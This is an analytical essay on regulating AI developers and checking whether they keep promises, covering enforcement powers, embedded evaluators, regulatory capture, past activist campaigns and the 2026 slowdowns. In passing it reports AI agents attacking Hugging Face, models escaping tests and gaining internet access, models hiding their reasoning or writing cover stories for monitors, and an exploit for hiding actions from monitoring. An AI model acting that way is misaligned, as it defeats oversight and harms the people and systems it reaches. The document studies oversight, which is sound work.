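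A regulator that spends its time persuading firms may grow too friendly with them. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group would see all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the firm, and be able to sue the firm if the regulator did not. Because the firm might win over the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

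No AI law goes this far. In November, members of the EU's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a civil society organisation and one from a company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, briefed the forum on its enforcement work, but a briefing is much less than access to the documents. In New York, the public can report suspected incidents to the state, but the law gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

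A regulator could show campaigners a list of the tests done on an AI model, their dates and the regulator's conclusions. Sharing everything it knows about the model would be risky, because the files might show how to steal or misuse it.

### Whether inspections and sanctions work

Researchers have tested parts of this approach more thoroughly than the whole. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with similar workplaces it had not inspected. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

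Fining one firm can influence others. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that when an American regulator fined a pulp and paper mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Most of the improvement came from other mills, whose managers had apparently concluded that the regulator was serious.

Inspections change firms' conduct much less when no sanction is likely to follow. In Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for inspectors to visit a randomly chosen group of factories about twice as often as usual. The extra visits uncovered more violations but barely improved compliance, because the regulator punished only the most extreme polluters.

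How inspectors treat managers may also affect how well firms comply. In 1994 Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite reported that Australian nursing homes improved after visits from inspectors who openly disapproved of failings but treated managers with respect. Homes did worse when inspectors were lenient or humiliating. In 2009 Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested responsive regulation more directly, among firms that Australia's competition regulator had investigated, and found only partial support for it.

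Some evidence also supports giving a third party, such as a union, a role. David Weil found in 1991 that unionised American workplaces had more frequent and more thorough safety inspections, and paid higher penalties, than non-unionised ones.

These studies are stronger evidence for inspections backed by a credible sanction than for any particular order of escalation. They come from industries where officials can count injuries or measure smoke, and an AI regulator has no equally simple measure of danger. It also oversees a few very different companies, so it has fewer chances to deter the others by punishing one.

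### What regulators can demand from AI developers

The table shows the position at the start of December 2026. It includes voluntary arrangements because developers often present them as a form of oversight.

| Arrangement | Who must comply | What they can be asked for | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that supply these models in the EU, with extra duties for the riskiest models | Documents, answers, access for testing, changes to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale or withdrawal |
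| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | A public safety plan that they follow, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of very large models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, quarterly risk summaries | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
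| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None before the law takes effect |
| Testing by government institutes | Developers that agree to it | Access before release | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, under their own agreements | Whatever access the agreement allows | None, though evaluators can publish |
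| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside evaluation, oversight by a board committee | None |

The EU comes closest to having a full pyramid of enforcement powers. The Commission can evaluate AI models before release and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It could not fine the models' providers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

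New York's law requires developers to report incidents faster than California's does. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that a large developer can face a penalty for not following its own safety plan. The law also covers smaller developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but they have fewer duties.

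The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures to oversee AI. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, describes a partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine models before release. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would make audits or testing compulsory, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that none has become law. In Britain, voluntary testing left the AI Security Institute without early access to one of Anthropic's models.

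### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He represents AI companies in their dealings with the office, so he saw this first-hand but is not a neutral judge.

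After the companies answered, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. By the start of December, the Commission had announced no fine under these powers.

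The EU may not have a clear case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The Commission does escalate under other laws. In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In October it accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the problems, and the company has four months to carry out that plan under an independent audit. Fakti.bg's *EC* reports that the Commission has since made preliminary findings of further violations, which could lead to another fine. An AI developer that refuses to cooperate can therefore expect more than letters, though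 the Commission has had longer to build its cases against online platforms.

California's new AI law, SB 53, proved less useful than its older ones. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish. The promised assessments covered, among other risks, losing control of a model, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

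California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office said it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has strengthened its safeguards.

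Bonta has proved none of this in court, and the case may take years. But a general law against unfair business practices let him act when the specialised law did not cover the incident. It also lets a judge order OpenAI to hand over evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a similar federal law, has also opened an inquiry into AI developers.

### What the largest European fine would deter

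A fine deters a company financially only if the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $47 billion a year. The maximum European fine would be 3 per cent of that, or $1.41 billion, which is less than the roughly $5.42 billion the developer would take in over six weeks.

| Chance of detection and the full fine | Expected fine | Share of six weeks' revenue |
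|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.14 billion | 2.6% |
| 25% | $0.35 billion | 6.5% |
| 50% | $0.71 billion | 13% |
| 100% | $1.41 billion | 26% |

A full fine would cost the developer only 11 days of revenue. A six-week delay to a new model would cost less than six weeks of revenue, because customers would keep paying for the existing models. If the delay cost a tenth of six weeks' revenue, or $542 million, the developer would have a financial reason to accept it once the chance of a full fine passed about 38 per cent. If the delay cost more than 26 per cent of six weeks' revenue, even a certain fine would cost the developer less than the delay.

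The maximum fine could be much lower, because the AI Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. Developers often publicise an unaudited run rate, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing developer with a run rate of $47 billion might have had a turnover of $15 billion the year before, which would limit the fine to $450 million.

Ordering the developer to withdraw the model from sale would hurt it more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of the developer's $47 billion annual revenue, a six-month withdrawal would cost it $4.7 billion, over three times the maximum fine. But European businesses that relied on the model would suffer too, and the US government might retaliate, so the Commission would probably use this power only in an extreme case.

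The American penalties are tiny by comparison. A developer earning $47 billion a year makes $1 million in about 11 minutes. The penalties alone are unlikely to change a decision about a release, although they can add up over multiple violations. A public finding that a company broke a safety law could also drive away customers or help people who sue it.

### The White House accord and evaluators inside developers

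On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

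The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders names no common evaluator or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The accord does state that turning its steps into law may make sense later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord requires. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding evaluators. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, says that examining a finished model just before release could not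 have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work itself, but the facts of the attack support the argument.

In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its results. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

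OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

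OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over the assessment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

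In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since an employee can usually ask any colleague a question. Apollo's right to describe what it couldn't see is still valuable, because it helps readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

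Both developers had wanted more control than they got. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, while it could still comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and only removed confidential information.

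An evaluator can report a danger but can't stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The findings would have more influence if a regulator received them and could act on them.

### Two charges of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can give a company subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold up prices, none of which the company could easily do alone. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. A few firms benefit from such a rule while many customers share the cost, so the firms organise better than the customers, as Olson's theory would predict.

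A rule that a company supports may also serve the public, so the company's support alone does not show regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and plausibly helped to cause it. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good.

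Critics currently accuse AI developers of weakening the rules that govern them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 the following year. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. SB 53 falls short of the public interest if that interest requires the state to hear about attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

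The industry's responsibility for narrowing SB 53 is harder to establish. Lawmakers might have narrowed the bill anyway, because they also had to satisfy a governor who had rejected a stronger one. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later asked the state for a stronger law after originally opposing the bill, though the company had denied opposing it. By August, stricter rules may have looked likely whatever OpenAI did, so the request is weak evidence of its earlier intentions. The evidence fits weak capture, since California still gets safety plans and reports that it would not otherwise have.

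The opposite charge is that large developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and a year later it circulated its own draft federal bill.

The charge fits that draft badly in one respect, because a new start-up would be exempt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind the draft would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules could still weigh more heavily on the smaller developers they cover, one of which might be Anthropic's next serious rival. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would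 take 2 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million and 0.02 per cent of the revenue of one earning $47 billion.

To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic wanted this effect (for example, with internal documents) and that lawmakers departed from the public interest as a result. Anthropic's support for a law doesn't show either.

The draft better supports the charge of weakening the rules. It would require regular outside reviews, but it would override some state laws. Only the Department of Commerce could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic might sincerely think one national rule would be better than many state ones, and such a rule would also suit the company.

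### How regulators can depend less on developers

A regulator with its own technical staff can tell when a firm's answer is incomplete. New York's new AI office had one full-time employee in September, though specialists from the state's financial regulator were already helping, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Developers will pay fees to the office, which should make it less dependent on the state budget. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a separate centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, that will evaluate advanced models and help review developers' safety plans.

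Regulators have to recruit from a small group of experts whom developers also want. Thirteen people wrote *Trust but Verify*. One now works for the California agency that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Officials who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to anger it, though these moves do not prove capture. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would help, but it might put some people off joining the regulator.

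Compulsory reports are better than voluntary ones because a developer can't simply stop sending them when the news is bad, but regulators still need to check them. In the autumn, three European organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can also learn what a report has left out through its whistleblower tool.

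Illinois's audits will add an outside check from 2028. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors suggests that these audits will be more honest if developers neither choose nor pay the auditor. Developers currently choose or pay all of the embedded evaluators.

Regulators can also share what they learn. New York's office can pass incident reports and risk assessments to other authorities, and Narayan proposes using a platform that state financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential files. Californian officials could then learn of an incident covered by both state laws within days of New York's 72-hour deadline, well before California's 15-day deadline. Regulators who compare reports would also notice if a developer had given them different accounts of the same incident.

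## Making a concession last and judging whether conduct changed

A group that has won a concession has to check whether the organisation did what it said it would, as a regulator does when it compares developers' reports. The group usually has no power to demand documents, and it has to decide what would count as success before it starts checking.

### Acceptance and new advantages

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He sampled them at random from a long list compiled from historical works, so they include obscure groups as well as famous ones.

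Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent, for example by negotiating with it. It won new advantages if those people got what the group had asked for.

| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a spokesman | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
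| Not accepted | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Of the 25 accepted groups, 20 also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the other 28. So a meeting with management is usually a good sign, but five of the accepted groups won no new advantages. Recognition of the union at Google DeepMind would be a form of acceptance, but the staff would still have to win the changes they want.

Groups that wanted to replace their opponents nearly always failed. Groups with a single issue, a central leadership and benefits reserved for members did better, and groups that split into factions did worse. Six of the eight groups that used violence won new advantages, while none of the seven that were attacked and did not fight back did. Gamson thought violence was mostly a sign that a group already felt strong.

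These results are fragile because there are so few groups in each category. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and argued that organisation and tactics made no clear difference once he set aside the groups that wanted to replace their opponents. He argued that groups tended to succeed during national crises, such as wars and depressions, however they had organised. Gamson disputed this. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalysed the data and found that factional splits and the wish to replace opponents did matter.

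Gamson's second measure records whether a group received an advantage, but not whether the group caused it or whether it lasted.

### How organisations absorb pressure

The classic study of co-optation is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region. It needed local support, so it let the region's agricultural colleges run its farm programme. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers.

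Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which people share responsibility for decisions, from informal co-optation, in which they share power. The colleges shared power, and under their influence the agency opposed other federal programmes that helped poorer farmers and gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. Ordinary farmers shared responsibility by joining local committees that mostly carried out others' decisions.

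Emerson's theory would predict this, because the agency depended on the colleges much more than on any individual farmer. An AI developer has the same reason to offer influence to people who can hurt it and committee seats without influence to everyone else. Someone who accepts a seat can check whether they have influence by keeping a list of decisions their advice changed. If the list is still empty after a year, they may be helping the developer more than their own cause.

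Organisations can also adopt the policy that critics want and carry on as before. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this decoupling in 1977, arguing that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, then protect daily work from those policies by keeping goals vague and inspecting little. In 1994 James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American companies had announced long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then hardly used them. If the announcement alone satisfies investors, a company has little reason to use the plan.

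thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects something similar of the framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law alongside its own policy. Two documents don't prove decoupling, since the company might follow both. But critics should find out which one its staff use when they decide whether to release a model.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Suppose a developer promises to read its models' written reasoning for signs of deception, and does so every day. Mills reports that, according to people familiar with the tests, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. If the developer's models did this, it would be keeping its promise but learning very little about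 whether they were deceptive.

A third response is to publicise good works, such as charitable gifts or environmental projects, without addressing the complaint. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts announced against American companies between 1990 and 2005. They found that companies publicised their good works significantly more often after a boycott began than before. The increase was larger when the boycott got more media attention, when the company had a better reputation, and when it had already publicised its good works a lot.

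Companies with both a high reputation and a long record of such publicity were the one exception. They were less likely to respond, perhaps because they felt safe.

Positive publicity appeals to an accused company because it neither repeats the accusation, as a denial would, nor admits that the critics had a point, as a concession would. The donations a company advertises may be real and useful, and McDonnell and King measured what companies said about themselves, not whether it was true. But if a developer accused of skipping a safety test announces a grant for AI education, the grant does not answer the accusation.

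### Repeated pressure can make a company more receptive

These defensive responses sometimes help the next campaign. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) tracked 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. It recorded boycotts against each firm, whether the firm set up a board committee on social responsibility or published a report on the subject, and how it handled shareholders' proposals on social issues. A firm can ask the SEC for permission to exclude a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or concede so that the proposer withdraws it.

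Firms that activists often targeted were more likely to set up a committee or publish a report, and firms that had done so then became more receptive to proposals. McDonnell and colleagues think this happens because a report gives critics information to use against the firm, while a committee gives some directors the job of asking about the subject.

Nike resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, arguing that it didn't own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities that had contracts with Nike, the company adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999 and audited them over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing an annual report and set up a board committee with four independent directors. Over two decades, it conceded all but two of the social proposals its shareholders submitted.

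Conceding a proposal does not by itself change what happens in a factory. Nike is also a consumer brand that students could embarrass, whereas most of an AI developer's customers are less visible. Even so, a group that fails to win its main demand may do well to ask for a board committee or a regular report. These require little of the company now and give later critics a starting point.

### The Fair Food Program

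Florida's tomato pickers have one of the strongest agreements that a low-power group has won. Growers said they couldn't raise pay because supermarkets and restaurant chains set the price of tomatoes, so the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, put pressure on the buyers. It began a boycott of Taco Bell in 2001, and in 2005 Taco Bell's parent company agreed to pay a penny more per pound. Other chains followed, and in 2010 an agreement with the growers' association brought in almost all of Florida's tomato industry.

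The resulting programme has four parts:

- Buyers sign binding contracts with the coalition. They pay the premium and must stop buying from any grower the programme suspends.
- Growers follow a code that covers wages, safety, harassment and forced labour.
- Workers learn their rights from other workers during paid hours, and can call a complaint line day or night.
- A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates complaints and audits farms, where it interviews a large share of the workers.

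Pickers earned about 50 cents for a 32-pound bucket, so an extra penny per pound would have added 32 cents, or 64 per cent. The actual bonus was much smaller because many buyers never joined. The programme says it has distributed tens of millions of dollars in premiums and handled thousands of complaints, most of them within a month. *I Am Not a Tractor!* (2017), by Susan Marquis, describes large improvements on participating farms. But most of the figures come from the programme itself, and nobody assigned farms to it at random.

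The agreement has lasted mainly because growers can't rewrite it and the workers it protects can report breaches themselves. The penalty is also quick, since a suspended grower loses several of its largest customers at once. Buyers outside the programme weaken that penalty. Wendy's and Publix, for example, refused to join for years and could keep buying from any grower, including suspended ones.

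Business customers could try something similar with an AI developer. Their contracts could require a safety test and a complaint line for the developer's staff, and the customers could agree to suspend purchases after a proven breach. Suspending purchases would be harder than it is with tomatoes, because a restaurant can change farms within days, while a bank that has built its software around one model may need months to replace it.

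### Counting cage-free eggs

Companies can also keep weaker promises if someone tracks whether they do. Around 2016, under pressure from animal welfare groups, about 200 American food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, most of them by 2025. The promises specified a product, a percentage and a date. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of campaigners, publishes lists of the companies that have reported keeping their promises.

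By 2024, companies worldwide had met roughly nine in ten of the cage-free pledges that had come due. Yet only about 40 per cent of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from about 12 per cent at the end of 2016. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that meeting every American pledge would take about 220 million cage-free hens, more than 70 per cent of the flock.

Part of the gap exists because some deadlines had not yet passed, and part because campaigners count pledges rather than eggs. If nine small hotel chains each buy a million eggs a year and keep their promises, while a supermarket that buys 91 million breaks its promise, nine of the ten pledges have succeeded but only 9 per cent of the eggs have changed. Large buyers can also weaken their targets. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, replaced its goal of 100 per cent by 2025 with about 70 per cent by 2030.

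The growth from 12 to 40 per cent is still a large change in conduct. Only part of it was due to pledges, because California and several other states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in the same period.

### Project Maven and the work that moved elsewhere

In 2018 Google made a concession to its employees that no binding agreement required it to keep. Roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google said its work was for non-offensive purposes, but it decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

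The concession cost Google little at the time. Internal emails that journalists obtained in 2018 suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of Google's parent company. Google never promised to avoid military work, and in 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, until the company removed it in February 2025. In a blog post he co-signed at the time, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis cited global competition for AI leadership. By December the Pentagon was offering its staff a platform that ran on Google's Gemini. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work.

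The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the agreement allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the lawyer Charlie Bullock says this wording carries no legal weight. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

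Refusing had become more expensive by then. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, and other suppliers were ready.

The pressure from staff was also weaker. About 5 per cent of the workforce had signed the 2018 letter, compared with about a third of 1 per cent for the April 2026 letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google signed the deal the day it received the second letter, leaving the organisers no time to collect more names. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes earlier attempts to stop the deal from inside the company. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed.

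Little of the Pentagon's work on Maven stopped, because other contractors took over Google's part. The project has since "become the heart of how America makes war", according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*. Measuring any delay would require comparing Google's schedule with the date its replacements delivered the same software.

Google may have kept some of its caution after the pledge ended. After an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

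| | Fair Food contracts | Cage-free pledges | Google's weapons pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the terms | Both sides together | The company alone | The company alone |
| Who would notice a breach | Workers and auditors | Campaigners, from company reports | Staff, unless the work is secret |
| What a breach costs | Several large customers | Bad publicity and a new campaign | Bad publicity and staff protest |

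The problem in the second row is particularly serious for military work. The employees who wrote in April argued that on classified projects, even Google's representatives can't know how the Pentagon uses the technology. In 2018 staff could have asked Google to promise a year's notice before it changed its principles. Google would have given up almost nothing by agreeing, and the notice would have given employees time to organise before February 2025.

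### What caused the slowdown of 2026

The cause of the first concession over Maven is fairly clear, but it is less clear how long the concession lasted. The cause of the delays at AI developers in 2026 is harder to identify because many things happened at once.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That month, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures by the end of July. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

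The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and they addressed their demand to the government, so this was not simply staff putting pressure on management. The statement may also have helped by showing executives that their rivals were worried too, so that they had less reason to fear delaying alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

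OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

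In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. Anthropic announced its delay six days later.

Accounts differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to a model's release and limits on its use by employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the pause on general releases from a six-week delay to the next model's early training, which moved from November to January. It also reported that Anthropic had kept updating its best models in recent months. Someone who read only that Anthropic had "paused"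 could easily think that much more had stopped.

At least five explanations are plausible:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | OpenAI paused right after its September incident | Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay | Internal memos from before and after each incident |
| Staff pressure | Developers depend on researchers, many of whom were alarmed | Anthropic mentioned a pretraining delay in Mills's article, so the article probably didn't cause it | Records of objections or threats to leave before the decision |
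| The share offering | Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after listing | Amodei had called for slowing down two months earlier | The date of the decision, and what advisers said about it |
| Elections and expected laws | Democrats had just won Congress and promised AI regulation | OpenAI's pauses came before the election | Whether delays continue if Congress passes nothing |
| Rivals' delays | OpenAI had paused first | Anthropic delayed without a matching promise from OpenAI | Whether Anthropic speeds up when a rival does |

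The incident best explains OpenAI's September pause, which began soon afterwards and ended once the company said it had fixed the flaws. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive, which could be true even if the summer's incidents had changed what he thought was prudent. The share offering may better explain the timing of Anthropic's announcement than its decision to delay.

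The election probably made the announcement more useful to Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* describes Democrats in Congress calling for urgent oversight after Mills's article. A company that has already delayed a model can better advise them on legislation, and Amodei proposed a law in the same essay.

Comparing developers would help to identify what caused the delay. Models from Google and Meta also escaped from tests, and staff at both companies signed the July statement, but both companies' shares have traded for years, so a similar delay at either would be hard to attribute to a share offering. Looking at developers outside the United States would similarly help to separate out the effect of the American election.

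Amodei (2026) describes another mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this claim, but it fits Emerson's theory of dependence, and rivals' recruiters could confirm or deny it.

### How much credit a campaign can claim

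Suppose a developer had a 50 per cent chance of delaying its model without any staff pressure, and a 70 per cent chance with it. The developer delays. If pressure never makes a delay less likely, the chance that it made the difference is:

(70 − 50) ÷ 70 = 29 per cent

The staff raised the chance of a delay considerably, which helps people decide whether to try again. But the delay would more likely than not have happened without the staff, so they should not claim the whole result.

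This calculation can also give too little credit. If the incidents and the election would each have been enough to cause the delay, removing either would have changed nothing, so by this test neither made the difference, even though something must have caused the delay. When several pressures point the same way, it is more useful for a group to ask whether its own pressure would have mattered if one of the others had been absent.

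### Checking a claimed change

A group that wants to know whether an organisation has really changed could work through these steps:

1. Record the old conduct before any announcement. Without a figure for how many tests a developer ran last year, nobody can tell whether it runs more now.
2. Name the activity that changed. Training a model, letting staff use it and selling it are separate, and a company can stop one while the others continue.
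3. Find out who can reverse the change, and how much notice they have to give.
4. Look for costs that are hard to fake. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. That is about 2 per cent of its workforce, though the share of its model builders must be larger, and former colleagues would notice if they never moved.
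5. Get confirmation from someone the organisation can't overrule. METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but in late October they had not verified this.
6. Ask the people closest to the work, and give them a safe way to answer. The tomato pickers' complaint line finds problems between audits.
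7. Check whether the activity has moved to another supplier, a subsidiary or a model that the promise doesn't cover.
8. Count by size as well as by number, so that one large organisation that breaks its promise doesn't disappear among many small ones that keep theirs.
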